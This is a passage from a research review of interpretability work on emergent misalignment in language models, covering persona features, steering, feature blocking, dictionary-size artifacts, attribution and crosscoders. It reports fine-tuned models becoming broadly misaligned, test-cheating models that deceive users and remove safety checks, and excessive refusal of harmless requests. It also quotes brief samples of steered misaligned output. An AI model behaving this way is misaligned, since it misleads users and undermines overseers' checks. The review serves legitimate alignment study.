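A large increase shows only that a feature became more active, so Wang and colleagues next tested the features by steering. They added each of the 1,000 directions to the original GPT-4o at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misbehavior. For each of these, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment under this limit. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction along these features also made them behave better. The researchers chose to keep ten features, so that number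 doesn't estimate how many causes there are.

### The toxic persona

Feature #10 produced the most misalignment. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chat data, it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its rules, especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activation is higher on a random prompt of this kind than on a random ordinary instruction 96% of the time. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with the feature, the model answered like a comic-book villain. They call #10 a persona feature because it seems to represent a whole character with consistent traits.

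Wang and colleagues also have evidence for their explanation that training strengthens a bad persona because the persona makes wrong advice more probable. When they steered the original GPT-4o with the feature, answers in every wrong-advice set became more probable, and answers in nearly all the correct-advice sets became less probable. There would be no reason to expect this from a feature that merely accompanied misbehavior.

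On the activity test, the change in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result is partly circular, because the researchers found the feature by looking for increases in nine of those same misaligned models. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are a fairer check, since they did not contribute to the ranking. But GPT-4o wrote both the good and bad advice, and the feature was less informative about other data. After fine-tuning on human-written text, GPT-4o also gave some misaligned answers, mixed with many incoherent ones, while the feature stayed mostly inactive. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, and they may well be right, but an auditor who monitored only this feature (#10) would not have noticed it.

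The feature can also be active without any measured misbehavior. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in varying proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment became measurable when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. Activation of the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5% incorrect data, where the misalignment score was still zero. This could make the feature useful as an early warning. It also suggests either that the feature must pass some threshold before behavior changes, or that 44 prompts are too few to catch rare misbehavior. Sampling many more answers from the 5% models would help distinguish these explanations.

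Retraining produced a similar mismatch. About 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment from the insecure-code model, and the feature's activity fell too. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the feature's activity did not return to its original level. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about such quick recoveries, because in its own cycles of misalignment and realignment, rapid realignment largely disappeared after controlling for response length. The paper also found that some internal signs of misalignment, measured in the weights that fine-tuning adds, did not consistently track behavior.

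### Sarcasm and other kinds of misbehavior

Six of the nine features other than the toxic persona relate to sarcasm, some directly and some loosely. They respond to sarcastic advice, satire, sarcastic characters in fiction, descriptions of what not to do, understatement and scathing reviews. The remaining three respond to fiction or first-person narrative. The highest similarities among the ten directions are between four of the sarcasm features. If the toxic persona were the only cause, the other nine features should instead be weaker versions of it.

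To see whether these differences affect behavior, Wang and colleagues used a broader set of 179 prompts and scored several categories of misbehavior separately, which together make up a misalignment profile. Steering with different features gave different profiles, and so did fine-tuning on different data. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Training on subtly wrong advice led to fewer illegal suggestions and absurd answers than training on obviously wrong advice. No fine-tuned model's profile matched the profile produced by steering with any single feature.

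A mix of features could explain why a model's misbehavior doesn't match the profile of any single feature. Suppose one feature alone makes a model recommend crimes in 30% of its answers and get facts wrong in none, while another alone gives 10% and 40%. A model with half of each effect would show 20% of both and match neither profile. But a single cause could also produce mismatched profiles if each training set added its own habits. A model fine-tuned on insecure code wasn't trained to give wrong advice, which may be why it makes fewer factual errors than the other models.

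The pattern of active features is harder to explain with one cause. Training on obviously wrong advice raised the satire feature and the feature for sarcasm in fiction, while training on subtly wrong advice raised the understatement feature. Steering with the sarcasm feature produces absurd answers most readily, and the models in which it was more active gave more of them. So the features predict something about the kind of misbehavior as well as the amount. Wang and colleagues had only one fine-tuned model per dataset for this comparison, and they say their understanding of how the features relate to behavior is limited.

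The misbehavior of models trained to cheat on programming tests also seems to involve more than one feature. These models scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts, but were more willing to deceive users about tools they lacked and to remove safety checks. The toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating version of GPT-4o than in the original. Steering the original model with this feature increased the removal of safety checks but not the deception about tools. Steering with a feature that responds to characters lying to one another did increase that deception. A third feature, which responds to descriptions of crimes, increased the removal of safety checks the most.

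Domingues and colleagues report similar variety among their 104 fine-tuned models. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ widely in which of the eight behaviors they showed, even though a single component explained most of the variance.

### Persona features in open models

GPT-4o's weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on it. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) tried a similar search on two small public models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. They took the difference in mean activations between the fine-tuned and original models at the last token before the answer, then looked for the SAE features with the most similar directions. From the top 200 in one layer of each model, they picked ten that seemed relevant to misalignment.

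Several of the Llama features resemble what OpenAI found, and they produce clearly different kinds of bad answers. One activates on prompts that tell the model to become an evil, unrestricted character, and steering with it produced a wish for a nuclear disaster. Another activates on psychological abuse, and steering with it produced a plan to isolate people who disobeyed and make them feel at fault. A third activates on requests for nonsense, and steering with it produced advice to make money by folding a paper clip 17 times to open a rift in time.

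Arditi and Chen also ablated all ten features at a single layer. This substantially reduced misaligned answers in both models and kept the answers coherent, but some misalignment remained. Other features may be responsible for the rest, or later layers may rebuild what the ablation removed. Because they removed all ten at once, the result doesn't show whether one of them accounts for most of the effect. The features also increased, though less, when Llama was fine-tuned on good medical advice, so part of their rise seems to come from fine-tuning itself.

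Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, dealt with that problem by comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on correct answers in the same field:

$$\Delta_j=\bar z_j^{\,\text{misaligned}}-\bar z_j^{\,\text{aligned}}.$$

This excludes features that rise only because the model was trained on a lot of medical text. They did this for medical, legal and security data in four models: the two that Arditi and Chen used, plus Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They took the 200 features with the largest increases in each field, read descriptions of what these features respond to, and picked 126 candidates across the four models. Some related to jailbreaks, sarcasm or manipulation.

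Of these, 25 (about one in five) induced misalignment when the researchers used them to steer an aligned model. A feature could count as a success if it produced misaligned answers as little as 4.4% of the time. At the other extreme, steering with a Gemma 3 feature for harmful jailbreak personas produced misaligned answers 62.1% of the time, while fine-tuning Gemma 3 produced at most 35%. When steered with this feature, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, occasionally adding that they were hypothetical.

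The 62% and 35% figures aren't quite comparable. The researchers tried several steering strengths and reported the one that gave the most misalignment within a 10% limit on incoherent answers. They did not optimize the fine-tuning in the same way. The result shows that one direction is enough to make Gemma 3 broadly misaligned, but not that the fine-tuned model's misalignment depends on that direction. In Qwen, the best feature reached only 16.3%, less than any of the three fine-tuned versions.

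To check whether steering with any feature would have the same effect, Vetter and colleagues steered each model with 50 features drawn at random from the same pool of features with large increases. The table gives the average of each feature's best misalignment rate.

| Model | Hand-picked features | Random features from the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
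| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

They give no such averages for Gemma 3, so the 62% case has no published comparison of this kind. In the other three models, the control shows that the activity test is weak, because all the random features had become more active during fine-tuning on bad data, yet almost none could produce misalignment. Even among the hand-picked features, the size of the increase did not predict the effect of steering. Gemma 2's feature for sarcastic praise had the fourth or fifth largest increase in all three fields, but steering with it produced a misalignment rate of only 10.4%.

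However, researchers who hand-pick features with sinister descriptions will miss any causes that look harmless. Wang and colleagues avoided this by steering with all 1,000 of their candidates, and their final ten include a feature that responds to ordinary first-person narrative. The open-model studies also confirm each other less than their overlap suggests. Three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues found to induce misalignment were already on Arditi and Chen's list, but both teams chose from the same SAE's features.

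Gemma 2 is the clearest evidence for several causes. Three of its features each produced misalignment in more than 30% of answers, compared with 27.5% for fine-tuning. On the same prompt, one feature made the model declare "One world, one people, all worshipping me", another made it lecture about the proper roles of men and women, and the third made it call for collective action in the style of a political rally. The three features have nearly the same misalignment score despite these differences. Vetter and colleagues see the pursuit of power and control as a common theme in most of the features that worked. That theme could be a component the directions share, as in the bottom row of the toy example, but the researchers did not extract such a component and remove it.

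### Inducing and suppressing

If a feature causes misalignment in the fine-tuned model, suppressing it should reduce that misalignment. Vetter and colleagues tested this with all 25 features and concluded that how strongly a feature induces misalignment does not predict how much suppressing it helps. The rates below show how much misalignment remained after they steered each fine-tuned model away from a feature.

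| Feature | Rate it induces in the aligned model | Left in medical model | Left in legal model | Left in security model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, no steering | – | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 5.4% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Advocacy of lethal force | 12.5% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 21.3% |
| AI and space colonization | 4.4% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, no steering | – | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
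| Megalomaniacal declarations | 35.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Gender morality | 35.0% | 11.7% | 14.6% | 9.6% |
| Calls for collective action | 31.3% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

Strong inducers are often poor suppressors, but not always. In Gemma 3, the feature for AI and space colonization is the weakest inducer of the nine that worked, but it suppresses misalignment about as well as the jailbreak persona does, and better in the legal model. In Gemma 2, the gender feature is a strong inducer but a poor suppressor. Vetter and colleagues call it Gemma 2's top inducer, but in their detailed results the megalomania feature is slightly stronger, and it is also the best suppressor by a wide margin. Llama's strongest inducer is also its best suppressor in all three fields.

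Several causes would explain the gender feature's failure. Steering with a feature can make an aligned model misbehave in a way that fine-tuning on bad advice never produced, and steering against that feature in the fine-tuned model then removes little misbehavior. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that suppression works best when the feature matches whatever drives the model's misalignment. One could test this by classifying the fine-tuned model's bad answers, then using the classifications to predict which feature will suppress them best.

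Features that induce misalignment weakly but suppress it well are harder to explain. Negative steering can go beyond removing what fine-tuning added and push activations well past their normal level, toward something else that happens to be safe. The random-feature control tested only induction, so it is unknown how often negative steering with a random feature at the same strength would suppress misalignment. Until somebody measures that, suppression by steering is weak evidence that a feature caused the misalignment.

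### Features that fall

Fine-tuning on bad data also makes some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) uses the same SAE to examine the 1,000 features in GPT-4o whose activity fell the most. Steering the misaligned models to restore some of these features removed the misalignment. The most effective features include those for answers in question-and-answer text, planning advice, peer support and, more surprisingly, sad news.

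The feature that had fallen most, #-1, was also the best at restoring good behavior. It brought every misaligned model's misalignment score below 1%, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. All the other re-aligning features made answers less coherent. On web text, #-1 is active on instructional, explanatory writing. In conversations, it is most active on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, and no other feature in the dictionary is as active there. OpenAI calls it the assistant persona feature.

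Vetter and colleagues found such features in open models too. In Llama, restoring a feature for the assistant describing its role reduced the medical model's misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, restoring a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced it from 27.5% to 1.3%. Politeness seems an unlikely cause of alignment, so this is another sign that very different interventions can suppress misalignment.

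Steering results suggest that losing the assistant persona doesn't explain emergent misalignment as well as gaining a toxic one does. OpenAI found that pushing down many of the best re-aligning features did little to make the original GPT-4o misaligned, while steering the toxic and sarcastic features could both cause misalignment and reverse it. When steered away from the assistant persona, the model became whimsical and abstract. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as active drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

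This comparison may underestimate the effect of losing assistant features, because OpenAI steered with one feature at a time, while fine-tuning weakens many together. The weakening of assistant features and the strengthening of others may also be parts of a single change. OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona suppresses its default persona. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) links the default persona to one direction in activation space and finds that some kinds of conversation make the model drift away from it. If OpenAI's speculation is right, fine-tuning a model to talk like a pirate should weaken the assistant feature about as much as fine-tuning it on bad medical advice does, without making the model malicious. A weaker assistant feature would then be a general sign of a new persona, and the features that strengthened would determine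 whether that persona was dangerous.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent different personas. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning on insecure code and in 73% afterward, and its answers as the same character became less stable. Across 1,000 persona prompts, activations varied along fewer directions in a misaligned version of Qwen3-235B than in the original or in a version trained on secure code.

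Fine-tuning on harmless data also causes much of this damage. Secure code raised GPT-4o's extreme ratings too, to 48%, and removed 60% of the stability across the four models, compared with 75% for insecure code. Costa and Vicente present the collapse as an addition to the shift toward a darker persona. But the assistant feature's fall could be one effect of a wider loss. Checking whether features for unrelated characters also weaken would help test this.

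### Blocking features during training

Joint change is easier to judge when researchers hold features down while the model is still learning, because they can see whether misalignment forms without them. *BLOCK-EM* does this with 20 features in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose them by comparing the original model with one trained on bad financial advice, then keeping features that could both induce misalignment in the first and reduce it in the second. During new fine-tuning runs they added a penalty to the usual loss:

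$$L = L_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^{0})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{0}-z_k)^2\right].$$

Here $z_k$ is a feature's activation in the model being trained, and $z_k^0$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The set $K^+$ contains features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

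Blocking these 20 features, chosen from financial data alone, reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six other kinds of bad training data, including health advice, legal advice and vulnerable code. This is good evidence that narrow training on different subjects causes misalignment through some of the same features. Blocking random features, or features chosen only because they had changed most, reduced misalignment partly or not at all.

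The intervention also left other behavior largely intact. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models still learned to give the intended bad advice, with performance only 4% lower. In Nadaf's experiment, by contrast, the narrow bad advice disappeared along with the broad misalignment. The blocked-feature results suggest that a model can learn to give bad advice in one field without using the features that spread misbehavior to other fields.

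After more rounds of training, however, the misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the one with the blocked features didn't prevent this. When the researchers repeated their search on the model after its misalignment had returned, they found new features in the same layer that could also steer misalignment. Blocking these along with the first 20 kept the misalignment rate lower, which suggests that broad misbehavior doesn't depend only on the original set.

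The new features may not have contributed to ordinary emergent misalignment, because training that penalizes one set of features can lead the model to rely on others. Ablating the new features in a model fine-tuned without blocking would show whether they normally matter. If misalignment barely changed, blocking would explain their role in the relapse, and ordinary emergent misalignment could have fewer causes than the relapse suggests.

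## Does the choice of tool decide how many causes appear?

The choice of tool largely decides how many causes appear, so the number of features a search finds should not be taken as the number of causes. That number depends on the size of the dictionary, the penalty in its training loss and the rule for choosing which features to test. In models fine-tuned on narrow bad data, one method found one or two features behind the misbehavior with a small dictionary and about six with a larger one.

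### How one cause becomes three features

The SAE loss penalizes reconstruction error and code size, and neither term rewards a feature for matching a cause.

Suppose a model has learned one aim, to please its grader, which shifts the activations along a direction $u$. Recipes, law and geography have directions $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$. All four directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. On an ordinary answer about topic $i$, the activations are $t_i$. On a quirky answer, such as a recipe with needless chocolate, they are $u + t_i$.

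A dictionary with four entries can reconstruct every answer exactly by using $u$, $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$. A quirky answer then needs two features, each with a value of 1, so its code has a total size of 2. A larger dictionary has room for a feature that stands for quirky recipes alone:

$$d_1 = \frac{u + t_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

This one feature, with a value of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$, reconstructs the chocolate recipe just as exactly, with a lower penalty. The same method works for the other two topics. Each dictionary below also contains the three topic features.

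| Entries | Features for the quirks | Where the general feature is active | Average code size on quirky answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $u$ | all three topics | 2.00 |
| 5 | $u$, $d_1$ | law and geography only | 1.80 |
| 6 | $d_1$, $d_2$, $d_3$ | nowhere, since it has no entry | 1.41 |

With six entries, the general feature is gone. An auditor would find one feature for chocolate in recipes, one for appeals to vote in answers about law and one for population figures in answers about countries. Setting the first to zero would stop the chocolate without changing the other two habits, just as it would if the three habits had separate causes. The directions of any two of these features have a cosine similarity of 0.5, like the overlapping causes in the earlier toy example.

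The activations are identical in these cases, which differ in whether the later layers respond to $u$ or to each $d_i$ separately. SAE training doesn't use the later layers, so it can't distinguish the cases, but an intervention can. Ablating the average of the three directions removes all of $u$ from every quirky answer, so with one cause the quirk rates would drop from 40% to 2%. If each quirk depended on its own $d_i$, the same ablation would remove two-thirds of each drive, and the rates would drop only to about 15%.

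### Splitting and absorption in real dictionaries

The six-entry case is an example of feature splitting. An early Transformer Circuits Thread study found the same effect in a one-layer model's features for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature. With 4,096 features there were three, which responded to letters, to digits and to base64 that encodes ordinary text, and with 16,384 there were many more. The researchers suggested that a small dictionary might summarize a model's finer features. If so, someone looking for a shared cause should start with a small dictionary.

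Splitting a general feature into specific ones can leave a dictionary without the general one. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary that has separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation. The training loss doesn't prevent this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial dataset on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features gets a lower loss than the best dictionary of two features.

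In the five-entry case, by contrast, the general feature survives but doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short", where a more specific feature for "short" activated instead. The specific feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from it, ablation had no significant effect.

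Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* puts the average rate as high as about 0.35 in some of them. Careful training may not prevent absorption, since *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies of concepts naturally allow solutions with absorption, and training can get stuck in these solutions. In an audit, then, a feature's failure to activate on one behavior is weak evidence that the behavior has a separate cause. For example, the "please the grader" feature in the five-entry dictionary does not activate on chocolate, even though the aim of pleasing the grader produces the chocolate.

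*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an extreme case. In each model, between 38 and 106 features jointly reconstruct the single direction along which activations vary most, and each feature aligns with it only partly. Someone counting features would therefore have reported dozens of things instead of one. Five of the ten dictionaries in the study had no feature that closely matched the direction.

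### Is there a right dictionary size?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that no dictionary, however large, lists a model's true basic concepts, so auditors can't settle the choice by using a large enough one. For example, if a network represents three colors and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each color and shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because a single "blue square" feature gives a sparser code than "blue" and "square" together. To check for such combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

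Small dictionaries are also unreliable, because they can miss information. When Leask and colleagues transferred features one at a time from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some of those features improved the reconstruction. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 had a match at every larger size. Some broad features vanished as the dictionary grew, as splitting predicts, but came back when it grew further. In the toy example, $u$ would eventually regain its entry. Auditors would benefit if this also happened in chat models, but nobody has shown that it does for something like an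 objective.

Under their theory, no dictionary can separate two features that are always active together in the training data. This matters for objectives because an aim that is active in every conversation always occurs together with whatever marks a text as a conversation. Anthropic's transcoder probably avoided this problem because its training text included non-conversational documents about the biases.

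### When one feature covers several causes

Dictionaries can also merge separate concepts. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single feature on artificial data containing two concepts. The second concept appeared in 20% of the cases containing the first, and never without it. Ideally the feature would have represented only the first concept, but it also pointed toward the second, about a quarter as strongly, because mixing the two lowers the average reconstruction error.

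In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, this hedging was worst at 4,096 features and below but still measurable at 65,536. So shrinking a dictionary to avoid absorption produces more hedging. Two unrelated habits that often appear together, perhaps because both occur in long answers, could end up in one feature. Steering with that feature would bring out both habits, and an auditor might mistakenly report a shared cause.

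A polysemantic feature creates the same illusion more directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers, and says a larger dictionary may split it into two sensible features. Feature 30277 in the Llama copy could be such a mixture.

### Choosing features by attribution

Testing every feature in a dictionary of two million takes too much compute, so the rule for choosing candidates also affects which causes appear. Wang and colleagues chose the features whose activity had increased most. This method requires a second model without the behavior for comparison, and it can miss a feature that causes the behavior but whose activity rose only slightly.

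*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes attribution, an alternative that OpenAI uses. It estimates how much less probable a particular answer would become if one feature were ablated.

Let $L$ be the log-loss of an answer $C$, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. Let $h_t$ be the activations at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar h$ their average over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, with length one. Mean ablation sets the component along $d_i$ to its average value:

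$$h_t' = h_t - \big[(h_t-\bar h)\cdot d_i\big]\,d_i.$$

If the feature helped to cause $C$, this makes $C$ less probable and $L$ rises. Measuring the rise exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids that. With $g_t$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to $h_t$,

$$L(h_t')-L(h_t)\;\approx\; g_t\cdot(h_t'-h_t)\;=\;-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((h_t-\bar h)\cdot d_i\big)\;=\;\delta_{i,t}.$$

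One backward pass through the model gives $g_t$ for every token, and the rest of the calculation is multiplication. The score is large when the feature is more active than usual and increasing it would make $C$ more probable.

To isolate the bad behavior, Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compute the score for a second answer $C'$ to the same prompt, one without the behavior, and subtract. The activations on the prompt are the same for both answers, since the model computes them before it writes either. Only the gradients differ:

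$$\Delta_i=\operatorname{mean}_t\Big[\big((g_t^{C'}-g_t^{C})\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((h_t-\bar h)\cdot d_i\big)\Big].$$

They then average this over many pairs. A change in activation shows which features are more active in the misaligned model, whereas $\Delta_i$ shows which of that model's active features favored the bad answer over the good one.

The approximation assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the current activation and the average one, so it fails when an effect has saturated. Suppose the behavior depends on a feature through the logistic function $\sigma$, the feature's value is 6, and ablation takes it to 0. The true drop is $\sigma(6)-\sigma(0)\approx 0.50$. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimate is $6\times 0.0025\approx 0.015$. A cause strong enough to saturate its effect could therefore rank far down the list. Averaging the gradient along the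 path between the two values, a method called integrated gradients, reduces the error but takes more computation.

Attribution doesn't show how many causes there are either. The formula uses the projection of the activations onto $d_i$, whether or not the SAE treats the feature as active, so overlapping directions all get credit. In the toy example with six entries, if the average activations are zero and only $u$ affects the quirks, the feature for quirky answers about law gets half as much credit for the chocolate quirk as the chocolate feature does.

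### The "provocative" feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and they sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers from it. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they sampled 148 pairs from it. They steered each model with the 100 features that had the highest attribution difference and with the 100 whose activity differed most between that model and a separate aligned one. For both models, the attribution list contained more features that could increase or reduce the behavior, and their average effect was larger.

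The same feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", came first on both attribution lists. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the strongest effect of any feature on either kind of list. In web text it is most active on emotionally charged political argument. The words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and answers steered with it use aggressive and often violent language.

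The misalignment and the flattery come from two models with different training, so the result shows at most that both behaviors can draw on the same representation. It doesn't establish a shared cause, meaning one thing learned in training that produced both.

The feature may also represent only a tone. A heated reply to someone complaining about a colleague will probably take that person's side, which counts as undesirable validation. A grader will probably also mark violent rhetoric as misaligned, whatever the question was. The attribution results count somewhat against this explanation, because they concern answers the models gave without steering. But even among those answers, the bad one in each pair could be the more excited one.

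One could repeat the attribution using only pairs in which both answers are equally calm. If the feature still ranked first, it would have to represent more than tone. One could also suppress the feature in the health model and check whether the advice becomes correct or only more polite. Until someone runs these tests, a shared tone explains the results at least as well as a shared cause.

### Crosscoders

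Attribution works on a single model. To find what fine-tuning changed, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that learns one dictionary for several sets of activations. For model diffing, it takes the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text, encodes them in one code $z$, and reconstructs each with its own matrix:

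$$\hat h_{\text{before}}=W_{\text{before}}\,z+b_{\text{before}},\qquad \hat h_{\text{after}}=W_{\text{after}}\,z+b_{\text{after}}.$$

Each feature therefore has two directions. Comparing their lengths gives

$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{after}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{before}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{after}}\rVert},$$

which is near 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and near 1 for one that seems to exist only after fine-tuning.

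Some of these apparently new features already existed in the original model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual $L_1$ penalty can shrink a feature's "before" direction to zero even though the original model uses the feature a little. The crosscoder may also represent the same concept in the original model through other features. Most of the features that looked exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B had one of these problems. In a case of emergent misalignment, the same problems could make a persona that the original model already had look new. Minder and colleagues largely fixed them by replacing the $L_1$ penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features in each batch of text and doesn't penalize the lengths of the directions.

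Features that really are exclusive to one model can also make separate changes look like one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that such features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models, whereas an exclusive one has to explain more of a single model's activity to be worth including in a limited dictionary, so it tends to combine several things. Reserving some features for what the models share, with a weaker penalty, made the exclusive ones easier to interpret.

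### One misalignment feature, or six?

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the method to narrow fine-tuning, which changes activations so little that ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the change. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences between the models and add a term to the loss that makes those features predict the differences:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\big\lVert (h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}})-(W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}})\,z_\Delta\big\rVert_2^2.$$

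Here $z_\Delta$ is the code with all shared features set to zero. As a check, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every reserved feature had an $R_i$ close to 0.5, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

They then compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with versions fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Two features stood out. Steering with the first made both the original and fine-tuned models misaligned. This feature activates on sexual role-play, manipulative persuasion and cryptocurrency speculation, so it seems to combine behaviors that OpenAI's dictionary splits across several features. In the medical models, steering with it often produced risky financial suggestions or general harm instead of medical advice. The second feature controls refusal. Strengthening it made the models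 refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them comply with harmful ones. Even with this coarse tool, they therefore found that fine-tuning had changed two things.

The count is low partly because Kassem and colleagues tested only the top three features for each model. It is also low partly because their dictionaries were small, with roughly 18,000 to 20,000 features, about a hundredth as many as OpenAI's. When the researchers trained a dictionary with about 114,000 features, they found around six related features associated with distinct harmful behaviors, and steering could confirm each one. They conclude that the larger dictionary had split one underlying direction. This is plausible, but the smaller dictionary may instead have merged six directions, as hedging would predict. Steering with each feature separately can't distinguish between these explanations.

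Kassem and colleagues also compared the main misalignment feature in Qwen's financial model with known persona directions. Its cosine similarity was 0.171 with a toxic persona and 0.175 with a refusal persona. These were the highest values for any feature in the dictionary, but earlier work had reported similarities approaching 0.4. The researchers suggest that their feature combines several kinds of misbehavior, while the earlier features each represent a narrower persona.

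Pooling would lower the similarity, but probably not by this much. An equal mixture of $n$ directions at right angles has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt n$ with each of them. Six directions would give about 0.41, and a similarity of 0.17 would take about 34. If the directions overlapped, as persona features tend to, it would take even more. An unequal mixture could still explain the 0.17, as could a difference between a direction learned from fine-tuning and one extracted by other means. The similarity is well above chance, since two random directions in Qwen's activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

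A low cosine similarity doesn't show that two features do different things. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. The model's later layers can also turn perpendicular directions into the same change in output.

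Comparing effects would therefore be more informative than comparing angles. One could ablate the average direction of the larger dictionary's six features in the fine-tuned model and see whether all the harmful behaviors nearly disappear or only become less common.

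## Do models trained on different data share one direction?

Models trained on different kinds of bad advice misbehave along very similar directions, and they rely on some of the same internal components. But most of the similarity disappears when one of the models was trained on code instead of advice. So a single direction probably doesn't account for all emergent misalignment. The directions could still have a common source, either in an earlier step of the model's computation or in something the model had before fine-tuning.

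### The convergence claim

In the toy example, the average of ten unrelated habits looked like a shared cause. Comparing separately trained models helps avoid this mistake. Two models with different training should have different habits, so a direction they share is less likely to be an average of either model's habits.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) claimed that misaligned models trained on different data share one direction. They computed each model's direction as a difference in means and found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, according to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that they also reduced misbehavior in other models of the same architecture by ablating one model's direction.

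The directions may be so similar because a difference in means between harmful and harmless answers reflects only that the text is harmful. The original model can also detect harmful text, and light fine-tuning would barely change this ability, so every fine-tuned version would yield nearly the same direction, whatever caused its misbehavior.

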